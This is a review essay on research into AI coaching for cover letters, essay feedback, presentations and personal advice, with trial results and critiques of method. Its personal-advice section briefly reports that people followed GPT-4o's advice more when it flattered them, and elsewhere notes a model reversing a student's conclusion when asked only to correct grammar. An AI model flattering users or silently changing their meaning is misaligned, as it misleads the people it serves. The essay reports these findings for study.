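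The main test scored letters on the same five principles that the tool applied. All the groups had taken the lesson, but only some had seen a model apply it to a whole cover letter. Another model marked the letters. When the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Haiku rescore them, the AI group's lead over people who practised alone fell from 0.38 to 0.28, and its lead over the editors' group fell from 0.20 to 0.12. Both leads remained statistically significant. Compared with practising alone, the AI group gained most on navigation (0.41) and formatting (0.36), where headings, lists and bold type are quick to copy from an example, and least on making it easy to respond (0.13).

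Two people also scored 100 of the letters, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.70, almost as closely as with each other's (0.74). This shows that GPT-4o applied the five principles much as a person would, though not that the principles cover what matters in a letter, and one of the two raters was the paper's lead author. By contrast, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, compared six models with human markers on student essays and found fairly weak agreement. The models gave higher marks than people did to short or underdeveloped essays, and lower marks to longer ones with small errors. GPT-4o wasn't among the six, but a bias towards short texts would matter here because the tool shortens letters.

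The interview choices avoid this problem because people made them without a scoring guide. They show the same pattern, except for the tie with the editors, but the differences are small. The readers were online participants who imagined hiring a social media manager, so professional recruiters might choose differently. A letter's quality score also correlated only modestly with how often readers chose it (0.28 to 0.35), partly because each letter was compared with only a few others.

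The five principles don't cover whether a letter gives an employer a reason to hire its writer. Both versions of the warehouse worker's letter omit the size of the loading schedule and whether the lorries left on time under it. An experienced logistics planner would probably ask about these details first, but the tool can only rearrange what the worker has already mentioned.

The experiments were also short. Participants practised once, the longest gap before a test was a day, and the comparison with editors had no later test. *Prior expertise may determine whether AI builds skills or substitutes for them* (Dolan, 2026) describes a three-month trial with 133 American patent lawyers. An AI writing assistant improved their drafts, and junior lawyers' drafts improved most. Whether the lawyers also built skills that lasted without the AI appeared to depend on their prior expertise.

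The lesson may also have mattered. In January 2026 the economist David Deming could find only a few good studies of AI in education, and they showed that AI without guidelines or guardrails harmed learning. By November he had read more than 75 studies, mostly randomised trials, and had become somewhat more optimistic (Deming, 2026, *The education of an AI skeptic*). The cover-letter experiments gave everyone substantial guidance by teaching them what to look for before they saw the tool's work. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a letter the night before a deadline has had no such lesson and may send the result without studying it.

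### Are an AI's comments as good as an instructor's?

Writing teachers usually comment on a draft and leave the rewriting to the student. *FOXGLOVE* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared instructors' comments with those of language models. Fourteen trained instructors wrote 696 comments on 69 argumentative essays by final-year high-school students. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 1,644 comments on the same essays. Both groups had instructions to address three set goals for each essay, such as making a clear claim or answering an objection, and to suggest improvements without rewriting the student's text.

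Two more instructors then rated 105 of the comments from 1 to 5 without knowing where each came from. The table gives their ratings of comments on particular sentences.

| Quality | Instructors | Models | Models' lead | Lead after adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 1.96 | 3.80 | 1.85 | 0.45 |
| Actionability | 2.21 | 3.61 | 1.40 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy of content | 3.71 | 4.35 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
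| Clarity | 2.85 | 3.42 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Relevance | 3.93 | 4.35 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy of location | 4.19 | 4.38 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Tone | 3.35 | 3.17 | −0.19 | −0.03 |

Raters scored the models' comments higher than the instructors' on everything except tone. But the models' comments averaged 87 words and the instructors' 38, and the raters often said they had given high marks because a comment was comprehensive. Liu and colleagues therefore fitted a line that predicted each rating from word count, and used it to estimate how the models and instructors would have scored with comments of equal length. By this estimate, length explains about three quarters of the models' lead in specificity and 70% of their lead in actionability.

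The adjustment probably overcorrects for length. The researchers fitted the line to both sets of comments together, and most of the long ones came from models. If the models also wrote better comments for some other reason, the adjustment would remove part of that advantage too. It is also hard to be specific in very few words. The models' true advantage at equal length therefore probably lies between the two columns. None of these figures is precise, because there were only two raters and they agreed only moderately.

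It is unclear whether students benefit from the extra words. On a standard readability formula, the instructors' comments scored at an eighth- or ninth-grade level and the models' at a second-year college level. The instructors also asked almost four times as many questions per word. They attached comments to 43% of the average essay, compared with 88% for GPT-5.2. A student who gets comments on nearly every sentence has to work out which ones matter, and beginners need an editor partly to help with that.

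Other comparisons also suggest that models are worse at choosing what to comment on. *SEFORA* (2026) compared models' comments with instructors' on college students' drafts and found that the models differed mainly in making too many comments, rather than in making them too long. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) found that, with weaker students, teachers commented 101 times on whether the work met the assignment's requirements and 59 times on points that needed developing. Google's Gemini made 36 comments of the first kind and 182 of the second. Gemini couldn't have known everything the teachers knew about the students, but more background might not make feedback fairer, since models' comments can change with how a prompt describes the writer.

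These studies compare comments, and better comments don't always lead to better drafts. In a writing experiment reported in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), drafts improved by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5 after AI feedback, with no detectable difference between objective and flattering versions of the AI.

### Do learners read the feedback?

In a large trial reported in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026) offered automated feedback to 1,899 university students on a compulsory online course in academic English. The students submitted 20,255 drafts over seven assignments. After each draft, they could open a screen that highlighted language errors, explained them and suggested what to do, but they had to make the corrections themselves. Half the students never looked at the feedback.

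Almost 50% of the students never opened that screen. Students viewed 13% of the 144,790 comments the systems produced. More proficient students tended to view more comments per draft, except for the very few at the highest level. This counts against the assumption that people who lack guidance will use an AI and use it well. These students had free, immediate feedback inside a course they had to pass, and many ignored it. People who seek out a chatbot for help are presumably more motivated, but they are a narrower group than everyone who lacks an editor.

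Four experienced teachers rated GPT-4o's feedback highly. In a sample of 581 comments, they gave those by GPT-4o average scores of 4.4 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 3.1 to 3.5 for those from a simpler system that filled in ready-made templates. Their main complaint about the template comments was that they seldom explained why something was wrong.

When students clicked "like" or "dislike", they liked 90% of the template comments and only slightly more of GPT-4o's, 93% to 95%. The teachers' scores for individual comments didn't reliably predict which ones students liked. Students rated only about 3% of the comments they viewed, so the ratings mostly reflect the opinions of the most engaged students. Coyne and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't test students before and after the course, so they can't tell whether anyone's English improved.

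In *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026), 81% of students used ChatGPT for feedback on reflective essays, and more than half of their 2,988 remarks about it mentioned a usable suggestion or a clear next step. But students who called the feedback helpful were no more likely than others to reflect more deeply in their next essay. An AI detector labelled 28% of the essays as probably machine-written and another 12% as mixed. If the detector was roughly right, students were sometimes getting feedback on text that AI had written.

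### Does AI advice make people's writing more alike?

Millions of people who consult the same few AI models might come to write alike, whereas a good mentor helps a writer sound more like herself. In an early experiment, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, 2024) had 118 people from India and the United States write about cultural topics with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western styles of writing and saved the Americans more effort than the Indians. This is a concern because AI coaching holds the most promise in places with few human coaches.

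More recent work suggests that much depends on whether people take advice or text from the AI. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use a chatbot however they liked. About half of those 55 had it write a large part of the essay. The rest took only information or advice, or hardly used it.

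The researchers used software to place each essay on a map, with essays of similar meaning close together. Heavy users' essays clustered in their own area, while lighter users' essays were spread out much like those written without AI. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among heavy users than among people without the chatbot. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, though they were just as satisfied with them. But heavy use wasn't randomly assigned. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more inclined to let the chatbot write, which would explain some of the neutral essays.

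A second part of the study avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT, each with comments from a human expert and the student's own revision. They gave the same essays and comments to three models. The students had made modest changes that took their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in the same direction, even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections. One student had concluded that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, but a model asked to correct only the grammar reversed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

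The effect of AI help also depends on what the writer asks for. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays with three prompts, ranging from a plain request to improve the essay to specific instructions about its argument. The rewrites scored higher for quality, but they varied 70% to 78% less than the originals in how they connected their parts. They varied more in the perspectives they included. When the prompt asked for a stronger argument with objections and replies, the depth of argument also varied more than in the originals. A model did both the rewriting and the measuring. Students had no chance to reject changes, so the figures apply to writers who accept every change. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates wrote their own essays with AI available, and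 the essays did not become more alike.

Teaching everyone the same five principles is bound to make their writing somewhat more alike, though this is less of a loss in a cover letter than in a personal essay. The similarity could still reduce what the warehouse worker gains. In the experiments, readers compared letters by people who had practised with AI against letters by people who had not. If every applicant for the planner's job used the same tool, all their letters might be easier to read, but only one applicant could get the job.

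## Can an AI teach people to give better presentations?

The warehouse worker also has to give a short talk at her interview, and an AI can coach her voice and manner as well as her words. Trials suggest that this coaching makes people less nervous and changes habits that software can count, such as how often they say "um". There is much less evidence that listeners notice. The largest trial in a real course tested a computer coach built before today's language models. Professors who didn't know which students had used the coach gave those students slightly higher marks.

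### How a system coaches a talk

Harsh, Prince and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Public Speaking Skills in Engineering Students Through AI*, describe one design in detail. If the warehouse worker gave their system a two-minute video of her talk, it would work through these steps:

1. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text, and the program cuts the text into ten-second blocks.
2. Audio software measures her pitch, loudness, intonation and speed in each block.
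3. Video software tracks her wrists, posture and facial expression.
4. The program turns most of these measurements into labels, such as high pitch, uncrossed arms or a neutral face, and attaches them to the words she was saying at the time.
5. A language model reads this record alongside one criterion from a marking guide, such as clear organisation, and returns a score from 0 to 4 with a reason. It repeats this for each of 12 criteria.

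The language model judges the speaker's structure and argument from the transcript alone, and her delivery from the transcript and labels, without hearing or seeing her.

The labels depend on what the program compares the speaker with. Harsh and colleagues compare each speaker with herself, so the lowest quarter of her pitch range counts as low and the highest quarter as high. A speaker who drones therefore gets about as many "high" labels as a lively one. RAP, an older system at a university in Ecuador, uses an outside standard: it classifies each moment of a talk as correct or incorrect, using rules and models that its developers built with advice from presentation trainers (Ochoa and Dominguez, 2020, *Controlled evaluation of a multimodal system to improve oral presentation skills*). For each skill, the share of correct moments determines a score on a five-level scale.

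Newer systems use language models to give advice as well as scores. Hettiarachchi, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of AI-Supported Evidence-Based Learning for Public Speaking Skill Development*, built a coach that first asks about the speech's purpose and audience. GPT-4o then scores the speech, and the system produces an improved version as text and audio for the speaker to learn from. Chang, Che and Zhang (2026), in *Designing and evaluating LLM-driven coaching agents for VR public speaking practice*, put the speaker in a virtual classroom with three animated judges. ERNIE Bot, a language model from the Chinese company Baidu, generates their comments. Each judge starts by naming a strength, suggests one or two small changes and ends with a short exercise.

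An AI can also help speakers prepare for the questions that follow a talk. *A Survey of Automated Presentation Coaching* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for conference speakers that transcribes a short talk, has ChatGPT write questions about it and reads them aloud.

### Which measurements can a speaker trust?

Ochoa and Dominguez reviewed earlier systems and found that automatic measurements could stand in for an expert's rating of something specific, such as eye contact, but not for an expert's grade for the whole talk. Even counting filler words takes some care, because "like" can be a filler or a verb, and some speech recognisers leave out "um" when they transcribe.

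Language models can grade broader qualities, but less consistently. Harsh and colleagues compared four models' ratings of talks by 20 students with experts' ratings. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed most closely with the experts, averaging 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On vocal expression it scored 0.45, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.11. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

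One disagreement shows how hard it is to say which score is right. A student kept their hands still, one on top of the other, for the whole talk. The human raters gave 3 out of 4 for body language and the model gave 1. Harsh and colleagues conclude that the model was more accurate, which is reasonable if the score is meant to measure whether the hands moved. But the student was trying to make a good impression on people, and the human raters don't seem to have minded the stillness.

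Other measurements are poor substitutes for what an audience values. Fourati, Barkar and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Experts' Perspectives on AI-Assisted Public Speaking Training*, report that the commercial app Orai bases its "confidence" score on filler words and long pauses. A long pause can mean that a speaker is lost or that she wants a point to sink in. The research system Web Pitcher led users to pause more often, which its evaluation counted as a benefit. The commercial apps' makers don't disclose how they turn measurements into feedback, and Fourati and colleagues had no access to evaluations of whether the apps work. *DeepSlide* (2026), which presents a system that scores delivery automatically, acknowledges that such scores may not reflect an audience's engagement or trust.

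Liang and colleagues note that the accuracy of pronunciation checks varies with a speaker's first language, and they list fair feedback across accents as an unsolved problem. Only three of the 15 systems they compared assessed content, by which they mean whether the speaker covered the key points without adding or omitting any. A talk can do that without making a convincing case.

### Fewer "ums", but the same muddle

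One student who used Hettiarachchi and colleagues' coach cut filler words from 6.3% of what he or she said to 1.7%. At 130 words a minute, that is a drop from about eight a minute to two. Suppose the warehouse worker does equally well, and this is the middle of her talk after a week of practice:

> We load the lorries in the order the orders arrive. I have trained a lot of new staff. The drivers often wait in the morning. A different order would help, and the bays matter too.

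She now sounds fluent, but it is hard to tell what she is proposing. Different kinds of feedback would catch different problems.

| Source of feedback | What it would probably catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Filler counter | She says "um" much less often | She has no clear proposal |
| Pace, pitch and gaze measurements | Whether she rushes, drones or looks at the floor | She has no clear proposal |
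| Language model reading the transcript | She doesn't say which loading order she wants, or why the new staff matter | Whether the loading order really causes the delays |
| Experienced logistics planner | The last delivery should usually go into the lorry first, and she should check whether late paperwork is the real cause | Exactly how often she says "um" |
| Listener who knows nothing about logistics | He can't repeat her proposal | How to fix it |

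If the system combines all its measurements into one score, that score could rise while the argument stays just as confusing. The language model could suggest a clear proposal, such as loading the last delivery first so that drivers can leave on time. But the proposal would be a guess about this warehouse, and she would have to defend it to the interviewers.

### Does practice with an AI calm people's nerves?

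The strongest evidence for language-model coaching concerns nervousness. Chang and colleagues recruited 120 students who were at least somewhat anxious about public speaking. Each gave a two-minute speech in the virtual classroom, listened to the three judges and then gave a second speech on another topic. The researchers randomly assigned students to hear the judges give either ERNIE Bot's comments on their own speech or a recorded script of general advice of about the same length. Students rated their anxiety from 0 to 100.

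| When students rated their anxiety | Personal coaching | General advice |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first speech | 65.5 | 64.3 |
| After the first speech | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| After the judges' comments, before the second speech | 44.6 | 58.6 |
| After the second speech | 42.4 | 54.7 |
| After another speech a week later | 44.2 | 56.5 |
| After another speech a month later | 46.1 | 58.2 |

Between the speeches, anxiety fell by 15 points in the group with personal coaching and by less than three in the group with the recorded script. The script also told students that nerves were common and suggested a slow breath, so this advice alone can't explain the difference. A month later the groups still differed by 12 points (d = 0.65), although neither had received more coaching.

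However, the students gave every speech in the same virtual classroom, and they rated their own anxiety. Those who had received personal coaching also found the judges friendlier, which may have made them more likely to say they felt calm.

Anxiety that eases during virtual practice can return in front of real people. Kroczek and Mühlberger (2023), in *Public speaking training in front of a supportive audience in Virtual Reality*, had 73 people practise a presentation in virtual reality and then give it in a university seminar over Zoom. Their anxiety fell after the practice, but after the real presentation it had returned to its starting level. They had only one practice session and no coach, so longer or better practice might have a more lasting effect. Gegieckaitė, Zamalijeva and colleagues (2026), in *One-Session Versus Three-Sessions of Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy for Public Speaking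 Anxiety*, have published plans for a randomised trial to test how much the number of sessions matters.

Ayaz Yılmaz and Er (2026), in *AI-generated vs teacher feedback*, followed 30 Turkish university students learning English who received feedback from either AI or a teacher. After five weeks, anxiety had fallen more in the AI group, but both groups' presentations had improved by similar amounts. The study was a quasi-experiment, so the groups may have differed from the start, and with so few students it could easily have missed a moderate difference in performance.

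### Do speakers improve on the system's own measures?

People usually give better presentations after AI coaching. In Chang and colleagues' trial, students with personal coaching used 3.7 fewer fillers a minute in their second speech, while the others used 1.4 fewer. The coached students also looked at the faces of the judges and audience more. They added an average of 3.5 phrases such as "first" and "in conclusion", compared with one in the other group. But the coaching system routinely suggested adding such phrases, and using them doesn't guarantee that a speech is well organized. The coached students also sped up by 18 words a minute, which is good for someone who speaks haltingly but bad for someone who already rushes.

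The scores in Hettiarachchi and colleagues' pilot are harder to interpret. Seven Sri Lankan undergraduates recorded the same speech at least three times, and the AI's overall score rose for all of them, in one case from 30% to 66%. But the students had studied the AI's improved versions of their speeches to revise them, so the AI was partly scoring its own work. The pilot also had no comparison group, and most people would get better at a speech by repeating it.

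In Ochoa and Dominguez's trial, students who had scored poorly for eye contact in their first recording typically gained two points in their second, while filled pauses ("um" and "er") barely changed. Part of the eye-contact gain was probably not due to RAP, because people selected for a low score tend to score closer to average next time. Fillers did fall in Chang and colleagues' trial, perhaps because those students spoke again within minutes, whereas students using RAP waited about three weeks.

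### Does a live audience notice?

Ochoa and Dominguez's trial is the best test of whether the gains last outside the software. They randomly assigned 226 students on a communication course to practise with or without RAP. All the students recorded two five-minute presentations. Those in the RAP group received a report on their posture, eye contact, volume and filled pauses after each one, while the others recorded themselves on their phones. Professors commented on everyone's second recording. Ten weeks later, each student gave a live presentation to the class, and the professor marked it without knowing who had used RAP.

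The RAP group averaged 17.15 points and the comparison group 16.62, a gap of less than 4% of the maximum mark and an effect size of 0.25. The analysis covered only 180 students. It lost 26% of the RAP group and 14% of the comparison group, partly because RAP users had to book a room and turn up, so those who remained may have been more diligent.

The result is also less certain than the paper suggests. Ochoa and Dominguez report a statistically significant difference, but given the averages and spreads they publish, chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about one time in 11. The result meets the usual standard of one in 20 only if we count gaps in RAP's favour and ignore those against it.

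Earlier evidence was more limited. Of the 16 evaluations that Ochoa and Dominguez reviewed, 12 asked users what they thought of the system, but only three tested whether it improved their speaking when they weren't using it. The largest of those three involved 30 people who wore Rhema, a coach that displayed advice on smart glasses, and its judges found no significant difference. The result was more encouraging in *Exploring Feedback Strategies to Improve Public Speaking*, where speakers practised with a virtual audience system while a hidden person, rather than software, assessed their behaviour. According to Fourati and colleagues' summary of that experiment, experts saw an overall improvement among its 47 participants.

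Kroczek and Mühlberger had participants practise in front of a supportive virtual audience, an unsupportive one, or an empty virtual room. Seminar instructors who didn't know how each person had practised later rated the real presentations. They rated the supportive group as more confident than the unsupportive group (d = 0.84), but not significantly more confident than the empty-room group. They found no significant difference between the groups in rhetorical quality. Encouragement may therefore help the warehouse worker look more confident without making her proposal clearer.

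Trials of language-model coaches have not yet included a comparable test. Chang and colleagues had no outside raters, and the AI did the scoring in Hettiarachchi and colleagues' pilot. Hummel, Schneider and colleagues report in *Enhancing presentation skills* (2025) that most studies of automated presentation feedback still take place in laboratories. In a more useful trial, strangers would judge live talks without knowing which speakers had been coached by a language model and which had practised alone.

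That comparison matters most for people without a teacher. The public-speaking coaches whom Fourati and colleagues interviewed wanted software to handle repetitive technical exercises so they could spend more time on higher-level skills. Ochoa and Dominguez recommend automated feedback mainly for courses where students would otherwise get none. The warehouse worker has no other feedback either, but every student in their trial also received a professor's comments, so the trial didn't measure how much the software alone would help her.

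## Does taking personal advice from an AI improve people's lives?

A warehouse worker who asks a chatbot whether to give up a secure job for the chance of a better one might like the answer without acting on it, or act on it and end up no better off. In the largest trial of everyday advice from a chatbot, three quarters of people said they had followed the advice, but a few weeks later they felt no better than people who had chatted with the same AI about their hobbies. Longer coaching programmes have had better results, though mostly when researchers compared them with no help at all.

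### A trial with 2,302 people

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran in July 2025. The 2,302 participants were broadly representative of British adults. Each chose to discuss health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that part of their life. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

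In eight of the versions, GPT-4o gave advice on the chosen subject. These versions covered every combination of three settings:

- **Safety:** the instructions to the model either stressed safe practice or said little about it.
- **Actionability:** the model had to give either specific, concrete advice or general advice.
- **Personal information:** the model either did or didn't receive the participant's background, questionnaire results and answers about the problem.

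In the ninth version, which served as the control, people talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. Everyone filled in questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life before the conversation, right after it, and two to three weeks later. The researchers combined the answers into one well-being score. About 95% of participants returned for the last round, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the results.

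At that point, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Of the three settings, only whether the model had people's personal information made a clear difference: 77.7% followed the advice when it did, and 73.6% when it didn't. People who had discussed their careers were less likely to follow the advice (64.8%) than people who had discussed their health (73.0%), perhaps because two or three weeks is little time to change anything about a job.

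Following the advice did not bring a lasting gain in well-being over the control group, which discussed hobbies. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored slightly lower than the hobby group, whose mood the chat had lifted. By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02 points, with a plausible range from 0.07 points worse to 0.04 points better. If the scores have a standard deviation of about one, as such scores usually do, the trial rules out even what researchers would call a small effect.

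Participants also rated whether the advice they had followed made them feel better, and again the groups did not differ. People who followed the advice reported greater well-being than people who ignored it, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Someone who is ready to make changes may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

Harmful advice was rare. The researchers trained a smaller model to check every message before participants saw it, and GPT-4o rewrote any that looked harmful. People later reviewed the flagged messages, and the ones they judged potentially harmful made up 0.09% of all the messages GPT-4o had written. Without the filter, 22 participants, or just under 1%, would have seen at least one such message. Instructions that stressed safety did not reduce the rate.

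That figure leaves out any harmful messages the filter missed. It also depends on what counts as harmful, and the professionals whose ratings trained the filter often disagreed about that. The participants had mostly ordinary problems, so the result is weak evidence about people in a crisis.

Luettgau and colleagues are more worried that people weren't more cautious when the stakes were higher. Even among those who described their problem as very serious, 62% said they had followed the advice. This could reflect misplaced trust, but someone with a serious health problem also has the most reason to follow a suggestion to see a doctor. People don't accept all AI advice, either. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

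### What did the hobby group control for?

A conversation with a friendly chatbot can cheer people up whatever the topic. Everyone in the trial had such a conversation, so the researchers could test whether advice on a personal problem added any benefit. On their measure, it didn't. Because the trial had no group without a chatbot, it can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

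GPT-4o also gave the hobby group advice, making about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and most people said they acted on them. Someone who takes up running again after chatting about it may well feel better. The trial therefore compared advice about problems with advice about hobbies, which may have been fairly hard to improve on.

Well-being is also only one aim of advice, and the trial did not record whether anyone found a better job, repaired a friendship or lowered their blood pressure. If the warehouse worker enrols on an evening course, she may be more tired and no happier after three weeks, but glad of it after two years. The Ugandan mentors' bad news about pay helped students in the end, but a mood questionnaire two weeks later might have found no benefit, or even some harm. The Kenyan trial in the next section measured how people's businesses did, which is closer to what they wanted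 from the advice.

The participants also had only one conversation with GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024, whereas a mentor gets to know someone over months. Giving the model personal information was a small step toward that familiarity, and it raised well-being at the follow-up by 0.05 points compared with the impersonal versions, but this only brought people level with the hobby group.

### Did people really follow the advice?

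The 75.6% figure relies on participants' own reports. Some may have wanted to please the researchers, and others may have already been planning to do what the AI suggested. The figure also counts anyone who took one easy suggestion and ignored the rest.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) measured directly how much people follow an AI's advice. Its 400 participants chose how to invest a pension, saw an AI's recommendation and then made a final choice. If one participant started further from the recommendation than another, about 93% of that difference remained at the end. Most people seem to have changed their choice little, and adding a rationale to the recommendation made no significant difference. Choosing investments in an experiment is unlike deciding whether to talk to your manager, but the result suggests that the advice changed the behaviour of well under 75.6% of people.

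In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues also found that people were more likely to report following GPT-4o's advice when it had flattered them more during the conversation. The researchers didn't vary the flattery, so it may not have been the cause. A later section covers how often AI mentors flatter people.

### Does longer coaching do better?

Several trials have tested AI coaching that lasted longer or aimed at a particular goal. Their results depend heavily on what the comparison group received.

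| AI coach | People | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourish, a well-being app with a chatbot (six weeks) | 486 students | A waiting list | Positive mood higher (d = 0.33); no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress |
| Leon, a career coach built on Claude Sonnet (one session, results after two weeks) | 212 employed adults | No support | More progress on goals (d = 0.33) |
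| Leon | 218 employed adults | A written questionnaire | No significant difference (d = 0.08) |
| Vici, a scripted goal coach (ten months) | 148 students | No coaching | Higher goal attainment (d = 0.37) |
| Bloom, an exercise app with a language-model coach (four weeks) | 54 people | A version without the language model | No significant difference in daily steps |
| Sweetch, an automated diabetes-prevention app (12 months) | 368 adults | Human coaches | 31.7% against 31.9% reached the health goal |

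Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested an app called Flourish at three American colleges in autumn 2024. Students talk with its chatbot, Sunnie, about how their day went, and it suggests an activity, such as writing down three good things or complimenting someone. The app also encourages students to do things with other people instead of only talking to Sunnie. The researchers asked students to use the app at least twice a week.

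Students with the app also reported less loneliness and more belonging, resilience and mindfulness than those without it. Mindfulness held steady in the app group but declined in the waiting-list group over the term. Apart from mood, though, these differences only narrowly reached statistical significance, and the researchers tested many outcomes, so some may be due to chance.

The waiting list is a bigger problem because students who have just received a new well-being app may expect to feel better and answer the questionnaires accordingly. Luettgau and colleagues avoided this by giving their control group a chatbot too. If they had used a waiting list, their trial might also have found a benefit, at least right after the conversation. Two of the Flourish researchers, including the lead author, work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it. However, researchers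 without such ties recruited the students and collected the data.

In a more demanding comparison, *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially when the subject was negative. The experiment measured how people felt at the time, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would last.

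The career-coaching trial shows most clearly that the measured benefit of AI advice depends on what it is compared with. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) asked employed adults in Britain and the United States to set three goals for the coming month. One group only typed in their goals. Another first spent at least 20 minutes writing answers to questions about their career, what energised them and what mattered most. The third discussed the same topics with Leon, the AI coach, for about 22 minutes on average. Two weeks later, participants rated their progress from 1 to 7. The Leon group averaged 3.45, the questionnaire group 3.34 and the group that only typed in their goals 3.02.

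Leon helped, but most of the gain may have come from thinking about goals in an orderly way, which a free worksheet can also prompt. The comparison could slightly understate Leon's advantage over the questionnaire, because 53 people abandoned the questionnaire during the first session due to its 20-minute minimum, and those who finished may have been unusually diligent. These dropouts are also a point in favour of the chatbot, since a worksheet helps only people who complete it.

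Leon made people feel more accountable for their progress than the questionnaire did (d = 0.43), and people who felt more accountable tended to make more progress. This partly answers INSEAD Knowledge's point about not wanting to disappoint a human coach, since a program that asks questions and promises to check in seems to create some of the same feeling. It is harder to know from a two-week trial whether that feeling lasts after months of missed goals, with nobody there to be disappointed.

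### How do chatbots compare with human coaches?

The best-known comparison is *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022), which combines two trials with students at a British business school. In the first, which began in 2017, students had either six monthly one-hour sessions with a professional coach or no coaching. In the second, which began in 2019, they had either access to an AI coach called Vici or no coaching. Vici followed a script rather than using a language model. It helped students set realistic goals, asked them to commit to actions, and later asked about their progress and any obstacles.

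Students rated how far they had achieved two goals and how hard the goals were, and the researchers multiplied the ratings. By the end, the two coached groups had almost the same average score, 41.15 with human coaches and 41.11 with Vici. The paper's headline effect sizes are nearly identical (0.265 and 0.269), but these measure how much each group changed over time, and students without a coach improved too. Comparing each coached group with its own control group, using the published averages, gives less clear-cut results.

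| When students rated their goals | Human coaches' lead (d) | Vici's lead (d) |
|---|---|---|
| After six months of coaching | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Three months later | 0.21 | 0.37 |

The human coaches got better results than Vici while they were coaching. Their sessions then stopped, but students could keep using Vici, which may be why Vici's results were better later. With groups of 73 to 94 students, chance could also explain much of the difference between the trials.

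The researchers did not randomly assign students to Vici or a human coach, since the trials took place two years apart. The second trial overlapped with the pandemic and lost nearly half its students, compared with about 15% in the first. The students also judged their own success. The comparison is good evidence that a simple, persistent program can help people pursue goals, and weaker evidence that it works as well as a professional coach. Terblanche and colleagues suggest that Vici made up for its lack of intelligence by always asking about progress.

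A newer trial avoids most of these problems. In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) randomly referred adults at risk of diabetes to Sweetch or to a programme with human coaches. The human coaches held 16 weekly remote sessions, then met participants less often. Participants reached the goal if they kept their blood sugar below the diabetic range and also met one of three targets: losing enough weight, combining a smaller weight loss with regular exercise, or lowering their blood sugar. Staff weighed participants and tested their blood, so the result doesn't depend on how participants felt about the coach.

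After a year, the two groups had done almost equally well. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review that includes the trial, reports that the app's true success rate could still be up to about eight percentage points lower. Another review, *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, says that people were more likely to start and finish the AI programme, though this didn't produce better health.

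This result is encouraging for people who can't get a human coach, but Sweetch does little that resembles mentoring. Lalani and colleagues (2026) explain in *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* that it tracks weight and activity and sends reminders, which it adjusts according to how the user responds. Users most often named the tracking tools and the digital scale as helpful. Weight loss also has a known method, and progress can be measured. Reminders could help the warehouse worker finish her applications, but not decide whether logistics planning is the right career.

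### Is AI advice better than advice from a forum?

Many people without a coach ask strangers online for advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared AI advice with such strangers' best-rated replies, using 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, they collected the top-voted reply and another highly rated one, and had GPT-4o and GPT-5 write their own.

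The judges were 161 people working in fields such as teaching, human resources, counselling and fitness training. The paper calls them experts but says they may not technically be. Without knowing who or what had written each reply, they rated both models' advice above the top-voted comments for effectiveness, warmth and fit with the person's situation. The gap was wider when they considered which advice would do the most good over several months. They often guessed correctly which replies came from AI, but still preferred them. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on most qualities.

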